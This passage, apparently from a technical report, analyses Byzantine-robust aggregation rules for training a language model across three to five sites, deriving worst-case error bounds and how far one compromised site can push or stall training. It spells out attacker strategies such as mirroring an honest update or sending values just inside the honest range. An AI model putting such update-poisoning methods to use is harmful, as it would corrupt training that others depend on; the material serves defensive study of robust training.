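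Later papers changed the definition slightly. Allouah and colleagues discard only the f furthest updates, not f + 1, so each update is compared with n − f − 1 others. They proved that this version has a finite κ whenever n > 2f, including at three sites. In the five-site example, the extra neighbor changes the scores to 41 for A, 29 for B and 59 for C, so the rule selects B's 4 instead of A's 2.

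With three sites, the adapted version of Krum compares each update with its nearest neighbor and returns one of the two closest updates. The attacker, C, can influence which two are closest. If C sends 1, the closest pair is A and C, so Krum returns 2 or 1. If C sends 4.5, the closest pair is B and C, so Krum returns 4 or 4.5. In both cases the paired updates have the same score, so the tie-breaking rule determines whether Krum returns the honest update or the false one.

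C can also move further out. A and B are 2 apart, so C can send 0.1, which is 1.9 from A, and still be in the closest pair. A and C then tie, and if the tie is broken in favour of C, Krum returns 0.1, which is 2.9 standard deviations from the honest mean of 3. The error approaches three standard deviations as C's value approaches 0, so κ = 9.

More sites reduce the damage. The attacker's best strategy is to take one honest update and send its mirror image on the far side of the others. This works best when the honest updates are all equally far apart, which is about what happens when updates have billions of weights and independent noise. Three honest updates then form an equilateral triangle, and C reflects one corner across the opposite side. By moving very slightly inward from that point, C gets a lower score than any honest site and wins without a tie. For three to five sites, this gives

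κ = (n / (n − 2))²

or 9, 4 and 2.8. A short calculation shows that no other attack on the adapted rule does better. The original version, with fewer neighbors, is worse. If ties fall to the attacker, its κ is about 7.5 with four sites and more than 4.1 with five, where its own authors' guarantee applies.

The minimum number of sites has to be met in every round. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) stresses that only the participants active at the time count. A five-site run with one site offline falls below the minimum for original Krum. A three-site run that loses an honest site has only two updates left, and a trimmed mean would discard both.

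### MultiKrum

Krum returns one site's update, which wastes the work of all the others. MultiKrum calculates the same scores but averages the m lowest-scoring updates. The value of m differs between papers, which matters a great deal when n is small.

- Blanchard and colleagues, who proposed the idea, chose the updates one at a time, running Krum again after each choice. Their guarantee requires n − m > 2f + 2, so averaging even two updates takes seven sites.
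- *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* sets m = n − f − 2. That is two updates with five sites, one with four, and none with three.
- Bareilles and colleagues get their best bound from m = n − f, which discards only as many updates as there may be bad sites.

With m = n − f and f = 1, MultiKrum drops the single update with the highest score. In the example, it drops B and returns 1.5 with three sites, drops D and returns 2.33 with four, and drops E and returns 3.75 with five. It keeps C in all three cases. But if C sends −36, MultiKrum drops C and returns exactly the mean of the honest updates, which neither the median nor the trimmed mean does in the five-site example.

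MultiKrum's output can jump as a result. Suppose the honest updates are A = 2 and B = 4. If C sends 0.1, the closest pair is C and A, and MultiKrum returns their mean, 1.05. If C sends −0.1, it is 2.1 from A, so the closest pair is A and B, and MultiKrum returns the honest mean, 3. The attacker therefore has to know roughly how far apart the honest updates are, because an update slightly too far out has no effect, whereas any extreme number has its full effect on the median.

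In the worst case MultiKrum keeps C and drops an honest update. Replacing one with the other moves the average by the distance between them, divided by n − 1. C can be about as far from the remaining honest updates as the dropped one was, but on the opposite side, so the distance between them is twice as large. In the trimmed mean's worst case the rule drops the honest outlier too, but C's value doesn't enter the average. Doubling the error multiplies κ by four:

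κ = 4 / (n − 2)

This gives 4, 2 and 1.33 for three, four and five sites. Bareilles and colleagues proved that κ is at least 4f/(n − 2f) when n > 3f, which means at least four sites when one is bad. Their example puts f updates at −1, n − 2f at 0 and f just below 1. The updates just below 1 are false, but the rule keeps them and drops the honest ones at −1. The same example works for three sites, although their general proof doesn't cover that case. The derived values match this lower bound, so the published bound is exact for one bad site among four or five.

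The paper describes its results as the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. An earlier paper, *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022), had already proved a bound for an adapted MultiKrum at any f < n/2. That bound measures the error against the largest distance D between two honest updates, not against their variance. It can be converted into a bound on κ because the variance of n − 1 honest updates is at least D²/(2(n − 1)). The converted bound is 5.8, 3.3 and 2.3 for three, four and five sites, compared with 9.7, 5.8 and 4.4 from the 2026 formula. The older result is tighter at these sizes, although the newer paper doesn't mention it as a guarantee.

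### Minimum-diameter averaging

Minimum-diameter averaging (MDA) instead chooses updates as a group. Of all sets of n − f updates, it picks the set whose two most distant members are closest together and averages the updates in it. This is the previous section's rule for lists of groups of sites that could fail together, applied to the case in which any f sites may be bad.

The five-site example has five sets of four sites. The set without E runs from 1 to 8 and has a diameter of 7, while the honest set runs from 2 to 10 and has a diameter of 8. MDA therefore keeps C and returns 3.75. It agrees with MultiKrum here and in the smaller examples, where it returns 1.5 with three sites and 2.33 with four. With three sites the two rules are identical, since both average the closest pair.

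Blanchard and colleagues considered this approach before they proposed Krum, and rejected it because the number of sets grows exponentially. That objection doesn't apply to a handful of sites, since five sites have only five sets to check for f = 1 and ten for f = 2. Nearly all the computation goes into the ten distances between pairs of updates, which Krum also has to compute. MDA needs only n > 2f.

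For three and four sites, MDA's κ is 4 and 2, the same as MultiKrum's. With five sites it is 11/8, slightly higher than MultiKrum's, because the diameter depends only on the two updates farthest apart. Suppose the honest sites send 0, 5, 5 and 6, and C sends a number just under 11. The honest set has a diameter of 6. Replacing the 0 with C's number makes the diameter slightly smaller, so MDA keeps C's number and returns about 6.75, while the honest mean is 4. MultiKrum uses more of the distances and drops C's number in this example.

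### Bulyan

Krum and similar rules compare whole vectors, so they can accept an update with a large change in a single weight if the rest of the vector looks normal. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, argued that this gives attackers too much leeway in models with many weights. They proposed Bulyan, which first selects a set of updates using a rule such as Krum, then takes a kind of trimmed average of that set for each weight. They proved that the attacker's remaining leeway shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of weights.

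*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives the condition for Bulyan as n ≥ 4f + 3, so tolerating one bad site takes at least seven sites in total. As the paper describes it, Bulyan chooses n − 2f − 2 updates with Krum and then, for each weight, averages the n − 4f − 2 values closest to their median. With seven sites it chooses three updates and keeps one value per weight. With six or fewer there would be no values left to average. Even at seven sites, the condition on noise is the same as for Krum at five, because the formula for η again gives √18.

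Descriptions of Bulyan disagree about the counts. *FedGraM* (2025) describes it as choosing n − 2f updates and averaging n − 4f values for each weight, and *SpectralKrum* also gives n − 2f for the first step. With these counts, the rule is still undefined for three or four sites, because the number of values to average is negative for three and zero for four. With five sites, it chooses three updates and returns their median for each weight.

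This calculation is valid, but the original guarantee does not cover it. If the coordinator uses original Krum to choose the three updates and removes each one as it is chosen, the last choice is among three updates with no neighbors to compare, so it goes to the site with the smallest identifier. C may well be among the chosen three. The final median still limits the damage, because at least two of the three updates are honest and the middle value must lie between them. An honest value can be at most √3 standard deviations from the mean of four, so κ is at most 3. With the same five sites, the plain median has κ = 1 and the trimmed mean has κ = 1/3, so there is no reason to prefer Bulyan here.

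### Nearest-neighbor mixing

Allouah and colleagues proposed nearest-neighbor mixing, a step that can precede any aggregation rule. It replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, including itself. The coordinator then applies a rule such as the median to the mixed updates.

In the five-site example, the four updates nearest to A are 1, 2, 4 and 8. B and C have the same nearest four, so mixing replaces all three with the average, 3.75. D and E each become 6, because their nearest four are all honest. Mixing lowers the median from 4 to 3.75, which is also MultiKrum's result, and the trimmed mean from 4.67 to 4.5.

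With three sites, mixing makes the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and adapted Krum equivalent. Mixing averages each update with its nearest neighbor. The two closest updates are each other's nearest neighbor, so both become their common average. Two of the three mixed updates are then identical, and all four rules return that value, as do MultiKrum and MDA. In the example it is 1.5, which gives κ = 4. Mixing therefore lowers adapted Krum's κ from 9 to 4 but makes the median's κ four times as large.

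That looks surprising for a method which its authors call optimal, but they mean something different by the word. They prove that if a rule has coefficient κ, the mixed version has at most

κ′ = (8f / (n − f)) · (κ + 1)

When there are many participants and few are bad, the formula's leading fraction is small, and a rule such as the median, whose κ never falls toward zero, improves greatly. The fraction is about 0.008 with 1,000 participants and one attacker, but 4 with three sites. The formula gives upper bounds of 8, 4 and 2.7 for three, four and five sites when applied to the trimmed mean's exact κ, all far above that κ itself.

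The weakness is in the mixed rules themselves, not only in the bound. In the example that Bareilles and colleagues used against MultiKrum, with f = 1, mixing makes every update except the honest outlier identical, and any sensible rule returns that common value. The κ of the mixed rule is therefore at least 4/(n − 2), which is 2 with four sites and 1.33 with five. In the worst case, no rule in this section does as well with mixing as the trimmed mean does without it.

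Allouah and colleagues acknowledge that the trimmed mean is already optimal in order of magnitude without mixing. They still recommend mixing because it did better in their experiments with 17 participants, and they suggest that an average-case analysis might explain why.

### Why the published bounds are much larger

For the trimmed mean, Allouah and colleagues proved

κ ≤ (6f / (n − 2f)) · (1 + f / (n − 2f))

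which is 12 for three sites, although the exact value is 1. For the median and the geometric median they proved 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))², or 16 for three sites. Later papers continue to quote such figures. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025), for example, repeats the formula for the trimmed mean unchanged.

The formulas are correct, but their proofs have to cover every combination of n and f. The proof for the trimmed mean compares the values that the rule averages with the honest ones. It allows for up to 3f differences between the two sets, then doubles the result to cover false values that survive the trimming. For f = 1, this gives a factor of six. But in the actual worst case, C's value is at one end and gets trimmed, so the only difference is the discarded honest value and the doubling is unnecessary. The proof also replaces the squared deviation of that one value with the sum over all honest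 values. This introduces another factor of (n − 1)/(n − 2), which is 2 for three sites and nearly 1 for a thousand. For three sites, the two factors together account for the whole gap between 12 and 1.

Allouah and colleagues call their analysis tight, meaning that the bounds grow with n and f at the right rate. Theorists often ignore constant factors because they don't affect such rates. With three sites, n and f are fixed, and the constant determines whether a guarantee limits the error to one standard deviation or to three and a half.

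Bareilles and colleagues argue that several bounds previously considered tight are loose, and they improve the one for adapted Krum. The original proof splits an error into two parts and weights them equally. Bareilles and colleagues instead choose the weights that minimize the bound, which lowers its leading constant from 6 to (√2 + 1)², or about 5.83. At three sites, this lowers the upper bound from 12 to 11.7. Their lower bound is 1, and the exact value is 9. At four sites, the bounds are 0.5 and 8.7, and the exact value is 4.

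Ranking the rules by their published upper bounds on κ gives a partly correct order. The trimmed mean has the smallest bound at four and five sites. At three sites, MultiKrum's bound of 9.7 is lower than the trimmed mean's 12 and the median's 16, but its exact κ is four times as high as theirs. The bound on the lasting error in training, 4κG², contains the same κ, so a loose bound on κ loosens that guarantee by the same factor.

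The table lists the derived κ for one bad site, with the best published upper bound on κ in parentheses where one exists. For mixing, the bound comes from putting the trimmed mean's exact κ into the published formula. "Minimum n" is the smallest number of sites for which a published guarantee or the argument above holds. The last column shows how many sites' updates contribute to each value of the result, for three, four and five sites in turn.

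| Rule | Minimum n | κ, three sites | κ, four sites | κ, five sites | Sites' work used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible κ | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | – |
| Trimmed mean | 3 | 1 (12) | 0.5 (4.5) | 0.33 (2.7) | 1, 2, 3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 3 | 1 (16) | 0.5 (9) | 1 (7.1) | 1, 2, 1 |
| Geometric median | 3 | 1 (16) | 2 (9) | 1 (7.1) | all, with equal pull |
| MultiKrum, m = n − 1 | 3; originally 7 for m = 2 | 4 (9.7) | 2 (5.8) | 1.33 (4.4) | 2, 3, 4 |
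| Minimum-diameter averaging | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1.38 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Mixing, then trimmed mean | 3 | 4 (8) | 2 to 4 | 1.33 to 2.7 | 2, 3–4, 4–5 |
| Krum, adapted | 3 | 9 (11.7) | 4 (8.7) | 2.8 (7.8) | 1, 1, 1 |
| Krum, original | 5 | unlimited | 7.5 | over 4.1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Bulyan | 7 | undefined | undefined | at most 3, if defined | –, –, 1 |

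## How far one site can still push the model, and what the rule costs when all are honest

κ describes the most unfavorable set of updates that honest sites could send. In an ordinary run, honest updates differ mainly because each site trains on a different random sample of text, and random noise rarely produces the worst case. An operator therefore also needs to know how far an attacker can move the model on average, how this compares with the gradient, and what the rule costs when nobody attacks.

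The figures below for the push, the share of the gradient it cancels and the efficiency are calculated from standard tables for the normal distribution, not measured or taken from published findings. They assume one bad site unless stated otherwise.

### The attacker chooses within the honest range

Suppose again that honest sites A and B send 2 and 4, and that an attacker controls site C. If C sends 2.7, the median is 2.7. If C sends −36, the median is 2, and if C sends 100, the median is 4. The attacker can get any value from 2 to 4 without knowing the honest values. He sends the number he wants, and the median is either that number or the nearest honest value.

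With two honest sites and one attacker, the coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the three values for each weight. The attacker can therefore place the merged update anywhere in a box that has one dimension per weight and the two honest updates at opposite corners. The honest mean is at the center of the box, exactly one honest standard deviation from every corner. By sending huge numbers with signs of his choice, the attacker can move the merged update to any corner and cause the worst-case error, κ = 1, at every step.

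With more sites, the attacker can move the result less relative to the spread of the honest values. If the honest sites send 2, 4 and 8, the trimmed mean stays between 3, the average of the lowest two, and 6, the average of the highest two. If they send 2, 4, 8 and 10, the trimmed mean stays between 4.67 and 7.33 and the median between 4 and 8.

### The average push under ordinary noise

Suppose each honest site sends the true gradient for a weight plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, independent between sites. The attacker wants to lower the weight's value and always sends a very low number.

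If one of three sites sends a value below both honest ones, the median is the lower of the two honest values. Two independent normal values with standard deviation σ differ by 2σ/√π, or 1.13σ, on average. The lower one is on average half that distance below the true gradient, so the average push is 0.56σ.

With four sites, the trimmed mean discards C's value and the highest honest one, then averages the other two. On average, the lowest of three normally distributed values is 0.85σ below the true gradient and the middle one equals it, so C pushes the result down by 0.42σ.

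With five sites, the four honest values are on average 1.03σ and 0.30σ below the true gradient and the same distances above it. If the bad site pushes down, the trimmed mean averages the lowest three honest values, a push of 0.34σ, and the median is the second lowest, a push of 0.30σ. If two of the five sites are bad and push in the same direction, the median becomes the lowest of three honest values and the push rises to 0.85σ.

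With five sites and one attacker, the median does slightly better than the trimmed mean, although its κ is three times as high. The median's worst case occurs when the four honest values form two pairs with a wide gap between them, but normally distributed values tend to cluster in the middle. The trimmed mean discards the highest honest value, which is often far from the rest.

This reversal applies only to the steady part of the error. The median also varies more from step to step, and its average squared distance from the honest mean is about 0.20σ², compared with 0.14σ² for the trimmed mean. Over a long run, the steady part matters more because it accumulates faster than the noise. If the honest noise is independent between steps, it adds up to about 22σ over 1,000 steps in the average of two honest sites, while a constant push of 0.56σ adds up to 560σ. In practice the model's own gradient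 would start to counteract the push long before then, so the outcome depends on whether the push is stronger than the gradient.

### Rules that compare whole updates

Krum, MultiKrum, minimum-diameter averaging and the geometric median depend on distances between whole updates, so the push has to be calculated differently. With d weights and independent noise of standard deviation σ in each, every honest update is about σ√d from the true gradient and σ√(2d) from every other honest update. When d is in the billions, these distances hardly vary, so an attacker can predict them.

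Adapted Krum can select C's update if it is slightly closer than σ√(2d) to all but one of the honest updates. The attacker can therefore place C's update more than σ√d away from them in any direction. MultiKrum and minimum-diameter averaging can accept the same update, but they average it with n − 2 honest ones, which divides the push by n − 1.

To shift the geometric median, the attacker sends an update very far away in the chosen direction. This update pulls the median that way with a force of one, and the median moves until the honest updates together pull back equally hard. The forces balance at a distance of σ√d / √(n(n − 1)).

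The table gives the average push on the whole update in units of σ√d. The same units work for the coordinate-wise rules, because a push of 0.56σ on each of the d weights has a total length of 0.56σ√d.

| Rule | Three sites | Four sites | Five sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| MultiKrum (m = n − 1) and minimum-diameter averaging | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
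| Krum, adapted | 1.41, if ties fall to the attacker | 1.22 | 1.15 |

The geometric median performs best here, although with four sites its κ is four times the trimmed mean's. Its worst case occurs only when some honest updates are identical and others lie away from them, and independent noise in billions of weights almost never produces that pattern.

The trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median limit the push on each weight separately, so with three sites no weight moves by more than 0.56σ on average. Distance-based rules such as the geometric median limit only the total length of the push. With ten billion weights, √d is 100,000, and under the geometric median an attacker could put the whole push of about 41,000σ into a single weight. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault objected to Krum because it allows this kind of concentrated attack. Whether a concentrated or a spread-out push does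 more harm depends on what the attacker wants the model to do.

### How large the push is compared with the gradient

A push of 0.56σ means little until σ is compared with the gradient. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, introduced a quantity for this comparison, the gradient noise scale:

noise scale = tr(Σ) / ‖g‖²

Here g is the true gradient, the average over all the data. Σ is the covariance matrix of the gradients of single training examples, and tr(Σ) is the sum of their variances over all the weights. The noise scale is measured in examples, or in tokens for a language model. With a batch of b examples, the expected squared length of the noise is the noise scale divided by b, times ‖g‖², so the noise is about as long as the gradient when the batch size equals the noise scale.

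McCandlish and colleagues derived the progress that one training step can make at the best step size:

progress = maximum progress / (1 + noise scale / b)

A batch equal to the noise scale gives half of the maximum progress. Below that point, doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress, and above it the gain soon fades. The derivation makes, in the paper's words, "many unfounded assumptions". Even so, the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within an order of magnitude, for tasks where that size ranged from 20 to over ten million. The language model tested was a small recurrent network, so the prediction may be less accurate for current models.

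Suppose the total batch of an n-site run equals the noise scale. Each site processes 1/n of the batch, so the squared length of its noise is n‖g‖², and σ√d = √n ‖g‖. With the median of three sites, the push has length 0.56 × √3 × ‖g‖, or about 0.98‖g‖. A push directly against the gradient would cancel about 98% of it.

| Rule | Gradient canceled, batch at the noise scale | Batch ten times larger |
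|---|---|---|
| Median, three sites | 98% | 31% |
| Trimmed mean, four sites | 85% | 27% |
| Trimmed mean, five sites | 77% | 24% |
| Median, five sites | 66% | 21% |

These are upper limits, and they rest on several assumptions:

- The sites have equal shares of the batch, and the noise is normal, independent between sites and equally large at each.
- The attacker knows the sign of the true gradient for every weight and pushes against it.
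- The noise in each weight is proportional to the size of the gradient there. Noise and gradient spread evenly over all the weights are the simplest case.
- The run takes plain gradient steps, without momentum or an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, which rescales each weight's step.

Noise alone is not enough to reach the limits, because a push of equal size on every weight aligns perfectly only with a gradient that is equally large on every weight. If the gradient's entries are normally distributed, the shares fall by about a fifth, to 78, 68, 61 and 53% at the smaller batch. A gradient concentrated in a few weights would be much harder to cancel under the coordinate-wise rules.

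The attacker may not know all the gradient's signs either. With three sites, uniform noise and a gradient of uniform magnitude, his own site's batch would give him the right sign for about 72% of the weights. He could then cancel about 43% of the gradient on average. He can do better if he sees the honest updates first, as Blanchard and colleagues assume, or remembers earlier rounds. An attacker who wants to move the model toward a target of his own doesn't need to know the gradient.

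Adding sites reduces the push less in absolute terms than in units of σ, because splitting the same batch among more sites makes each site's gradient noisier.

Krum is much more vulnerable. When the batch size equals the noise scale, an attacker can displace the update it returns by about 2.4 to 2.6 times the length of the true gradient, which is enough to reverse the average step. With the geometric median, the attacker can cancel 1/√(n − 1) of the average step, or 71, 58 and 50% for three, four and five sites. Neither result requires noise proportional to the gradient, because the attacker can aim the whole push in any direction.

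### The push grows in importance during the run

The gradient shrinks as training approaches a minimum, while the noise stays roughly the same. McCandlish and colleagues found that the largest useful batch typically grows tenfold or more over a run. If the operator keeps the batch constant, an attack that had little effect at the start can therefore stall training later.

Under the assumptions above, the push cancels the whole gradient once the noise scale exceeds 1.05 times the batch size for the median of three sites, 1.4 times for the trimmed mean of four, 1.7 times for the trimmed mean of five, and 2.3 times for the median of five. Beyond that point, an attacker can stop all progress by sending values that are near the edge of the honest range but still inside it.

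Larger batches reduce the push but require processing more data. In the model of McCandlish and colleagues, going from a batch at the noise scale to one ten times larger reduces the number of steps by 45% but multiplies the data processed by 5.5. At that batch size, the attacker could still cancel up to 31% of the gradient with three sites. Averaging each site's updates over several steps before merging them also reduces σ, and requires less additional data.

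An operator can estimate the noise scale during a run by comparing the squared length of a single site's gradient with that of the average across all sites. The first comes from a small batch and the second from a large one, so the difference between them depends on the noise. McCandlish and colleagues used this kind of method for data-parallel training, with negligible extra computation. A compromised site could distort the estimate, so it's safest to make it before anyone suspects an attack, or from batches that one trusted site has split internally.

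### What the rule costs when every site is honest

Plain averaging makes the best use of honest updates when their noise is normal and equal across sites. The *efficiency* of any other rule is the noise variance of the plain average divided by that of the rule. The median of three has an efficiency of 0.74, so its output is as noisy as a plain average over 74% of the data, or about 2.2 of the three sites.

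Krum returns a single site's update. With billions of weights, all the honest updates are about equally far from the center, so choosing the most central one hardly reduces the noise. Krum's efficiency with n sites is therefore roughly 1/n, and adding sites barely improves accuracy when all of them are honest.

The next table converts efficiency into lost progress with the formula of McCandlish and colleagues, by multiplying the batch by the efficiency.

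| Rule | Efficiency | Progress lost per step, batch at the noise scale | Batch ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, three sites | 0.74 | 15% | 3% |
| Trimmed mean, four sites | 0.84 | 9% | 2% |
| Trimmed mean, five sites | 0.88 | 6% | 1% |
| Median, five sites | 0.70 | 18% | 4% |
| Krum, three sites | 0.33 | 50% | 15% |
| Krum, five sites | 0.20 | 67% | 27% |

A robust rule slows progress less when batches are larger, because noise then has little effect. With a batch ten times the noise scale, plain averaging achieves 91% of the maximum progress and the median of three achieves 88%. A laboratory that uses very large batches to finish sooner therefore already has most of the noise reduction that a robust rule needs.

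At five sites, the trimmed mean is fairly clearly a better choice than the median if the operator expects at most one bad site. The median reduces the attacker's average push by about 13% relative to the trimmed mean, but it wastes 30% of the data's statistical value in every round, compared with 12% for the trimmed mean. The trimmed mean also has the lower worst-case error.

MultiKrum with m = n − 1 discards one honest site's work in each round, so its efficiency is 0.67 with three sites, 0.75 with four and 0.80 with five. The geometric median's efficiency is close to 1 because, when all the updates are equally far apart, the point with the smallest total distance to them is almost exactly their average.

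These efficiencies depend on symmetric noise. If the noise is skewed, the median of the honest values differs from their mean even without an attacker, and the difference doesn't average out over time. Each site's gradient averages over many examples, which makes the noise nearly symmetric unless a few extreme examples dominate. When sites have different data, this averaging is no longer a reason to expect symmetry.

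### Differences in data do not shrink with the batch

So far we have assumed that the honest sites all estimate the same gradient. If they hold different data, their gradients differ even when each site computes its own exactly, and larger batches don't remove the difference. The bound of 4κG² on the lasting error covers this case, where G² is the upper limit on the variance between those exact gradients.

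For the trimmed mean with one bad site, the bound is 4G² for three sites, 2G² for four and 1.33G² for five. But a constant limit G may not exist. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues show this in *Robust Distributed Learning* with two honest sites and a single weight θ. One site's loss is θ²/2 and the other's is constant, so their gradients are θ and 0. The variance of these gradients is θ²/4, which grows without limit as θ does.

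They therefore allow the difference between sites to grow with the gradient:

variance between honest sites ≤ G² + B² · ‖average honest gradient‖²

In the example, the average gradient is θ/2, whose square is also θ²/4, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1.

They proved that no distributed algorithm can guarantee a bounded error on every problem of this kind unless

f / n < 1 / (2 + B²)

With one bad site, this means B² < n − 2, so B² must be below 1 for three sites, 2 for four and 3 for five. With two bad sites among five, B² must be below 0.5. When B is zero, the condition reduces to the familiar requirement n > 2f.

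An example with three sites shows where the limit comes from. Let A's loss be (θ − z)²/2, B's loss constant and C's loss θ²/2. If C is lying, the honest sites' best model is θ = z. If A is lying, it is θ = 0. The coordinator sees the same reports in either case, and B's gradient is always zero, so it doesn't help tell the cases apart. Since z can be any number, the error has no upper bound. The constant B² for the honest pair is 1 in both cases, which is exactly the excluded value. If the operator uses the median, the model stops at any point it reaches between 0 and z, because the three gradients there are negative, zero and positive, so their median is zero.

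The three sites satisfy n > 2f, but one of the two honest sites gets no information about this weight, which in effect leaves one honest site against one attacker. Something similar could happen even without an attacker when only one site has data on a subject, such as a rare language or a restricted scientific field. The other sites' gradients for the relevant weights would be close to zero, and a robust rule would tend to discard the only useful update.

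Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, offer a simpler way to see what B does. They treat the output of a robust rule as a gradient with an error, whose squared length is at most

κG² + κB² · ‖average honest gradient‖²

The first term is a fixed error that stops training short of the best model. The second is proportional to the gradient. If κB² is below 1, that part of the error is shorter than the gradient and the step still points downhill. Gaucher and colleagues' result for gradient descent requires this condition, and it guarantees a final excess loss of at most

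κG² / (μ(1 − κB²))

where μ is the smallest curvature of the loss. The result applies to strongly convex losses, which have one minimum and curve upward in every direction, so it is only a guide to language models.

With one bad site, the trimmed mean has an exact κ of 1/(n − 2), so the condition κB² < 1 becomes B² < n − 2. No algorithm can exceed this limit, so the trimmed mean tolerates as much difference in data between sites as any method can. Its guaranteed error is exactly eight times the lower bound that Allouah and colleagues proved in *Robust Distributed Learning*. For three sites, the published bound of κ ≤ 12 would have given an error guarantee only for B² below 1/12.

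Nobody seems to have published B for a multi-site language model run. Gaucher and colleagues' paper gives a general upper bound on B² of 2(L/μ − 1), where L and μ are the largest and smallest curvatures of the loss. This guarantees that B is below 1 only if L is less than 1.5 times μ, which is unrealistic for almost any practical problem. The bound is a worst case, so the true B may be much smaller, but an operator with dissimilar data would have to measure it.

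In one experiment in *Robust Distributed Learning*, each worker held images of only one handwritten digit. Krum, both kinds of median and the trimmed mean were each applied after nearest-neighbor mixing, and all failed to converge once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine. One bad site among three would exceed that fraction, and one among four would equal it. A single company would be unlikely to divide its data this way, but the experiment shows that rules that should tolerate nearly half the workers being Byzantine can fail at a much lower fraction.

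### Shuffling the data removes most of the difference

Unlike participants in typical federated learning, a company that owns all its training data can avoid most of this problem by shuffling the data and giving each site a random share. Every site's expected gradient is then the same, so G and B are close to zero. The remaining differences come from sampling, and larger batches reduce them.

The three national laboratories can't shuffle their data across sites. A company may face a milder form of this restriction if privacy law or a customer contract ties some of its data to one region. It could still shuffle the rest, but would then need to monitor the parts of the model that depend on the restricted data.

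Shuffling works best when the sites merge gradients at every step. In DiLoCo-style training, the sites' weights differ slightly after the first local step, so they compute their next gradients at different points. An early difference in sampling therefore affects every later step before the merge.

In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) separate a site's outer gradient into its expected value and random noise. If the sites draw data from the same distribution and start from identical weights and optimizer states, the expected values are identical however many steps the sites take, so any differences between their outer gradients are noise.

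In practice the optimizer states differ between sites, because each site's optimizer keeps running averages of past gradients and DiLoCo synchronizes the weights but not these averages. Two sites can therefore start a round from the same weights and still have different expected updates. Sharing the optimizer states would remove this difference, but it would add traffic and another channel that a compromised site could corrupt.

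Adaptive optimizers also change what the honest mean represents. Adam divides each weight's step by a measure of how large its recent gradients were, so averaging the sites' steps gives a different result from taking one step with their average gradient. In an experiment by Belilovsky and colleagues with a 178-million-parameter model and eight replicas, the loss under AdamW, a common version of Adam, rose from 2.880 in ordinary data-parallel training to 2.932 with merging at every step, and to 2.952 with merging every 30 steps. The outer optimizer also differed, and eight replicas are more than a few sites, but the result suggests that much of the increase comes from transforming the gradients separately. A robust rule can't undo that, because it can at best recover the mean of the honest outer gradients, which already differs from the ordinary update.

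### Honest outer gradients are nearly perpendicular

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct published measurement, the cosine similarity between replicas' outer gradients. This is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. It was about 0.1 early in training, close to 0 for most of the run and about −0.1 at the end. Larger models had lower values. Replicas agreed noticeably more in the first layer of the network than in the rest.

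The replicas still learned. In the same paper, a one-billion-parameter model trained with DiLoCo on two replicas reached a loss of 2.49, the same as ordinary data-parallel training. The updates share a small component that adds up over many merges, while their differences largely cancel. That is enough for plain averaging to work, but a robust rule has to compare the updates within each merge, where they have almost nothing in common.

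For two honest updates of equal length with cosine similarity c, the honest spread divided by the squared length of their mean is

(1 − c) / (1 + c)

This is 0.82, 1 and 1.22 for similarities of 0.1, 0 and −0.1. So for most of the run, the honest standard deviation is about as long as the honest mean, and the median of three can be wrong by exactly one standard deviation.

Suppose the attacker sees both honest updates and, for each entry, moves the median to whichever of the two honest values most opposes their mean. If the entries are normally distributed, the attacker can cancel about 58% of the honest step when the similarity between the honest updates is 0.1, 64% when it is 0 and 70% when it is −0.1. These percentages are again calculated rather than measured.

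They may understate the effect on learning, because most of each honest step is noise that later merges would cancel. If a similarity of 0.1 comes from a shared direction plus independent noise, the noise in each update is three times as long as the shared part. A constant push of 0.56σ per weight can then be up to 1.7 times as long as the shared part, which is enough to reverse it.

Independent noise around a shared direction can't explain the negative cosines at the end of training. The honest updates seem to oppose one another slightly at that stage, possibly because each replica keeps its own optimizer state. The cosine doesn't separate noise from differences that persist from one merge to the next. The choice of defense depends on how much of each there is, because averaging over more data or more rounds reduces only the noise.

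The number of local steps, H, offers only limited control over how well the sites agree. Douillard and colleagues report that a very small H gives short, noisy outer gradients, while a very large one lets the replicas drift apart. Changing the optimizer may work better. *MuLoCo* replaces AdamW inside DiLoCo with Muon, which evens out the strength of an update across directions, and reports that the workers' updates have a more consistent shape. Belilovsky and colleagues recommend optimizers that spread the noise evenly over all directions. With one of these, SPlus, eight replicas of the 178-million-parameter model did about as well as ordinary training, with a loss of 2.851 compared with 2.853.

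Neither group tested an attacker, and better results under averaging don't guarantee a smaller push from a dishonest site. Under a coordinate-wise rule, spreading the noise evenly reduces the largest error an attacker can cause in any one weight, but it doesn't change the length of the total push if the total noise stays the same. The honest updates have to agree more closely relative to their length to limit the total push. An operator can check this agreement by recording the updates' cosine similarity during an ordinary run.

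## What attack experiments show, and how far they apply to a few sites

The figures in the previous section come from a model of the noise. Researchers have also attacked real training runs, usually on two small image tasks, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs). Both have ten classes, so random guessing gives about 10% accuracy.

### Small shifts that look ordinary

A robust rule easily discards an update that lies far from all the others. The attack in *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) therefore keeps the false updates close to the honest ones. For each weight, the attacker estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the workers' updates, and every corrupted worker sends μ + zσ, with z around 1. No single value looks unusual, but the shift has the same direction in every round, so it accumulates while the noise in the honest updates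 cancels out.

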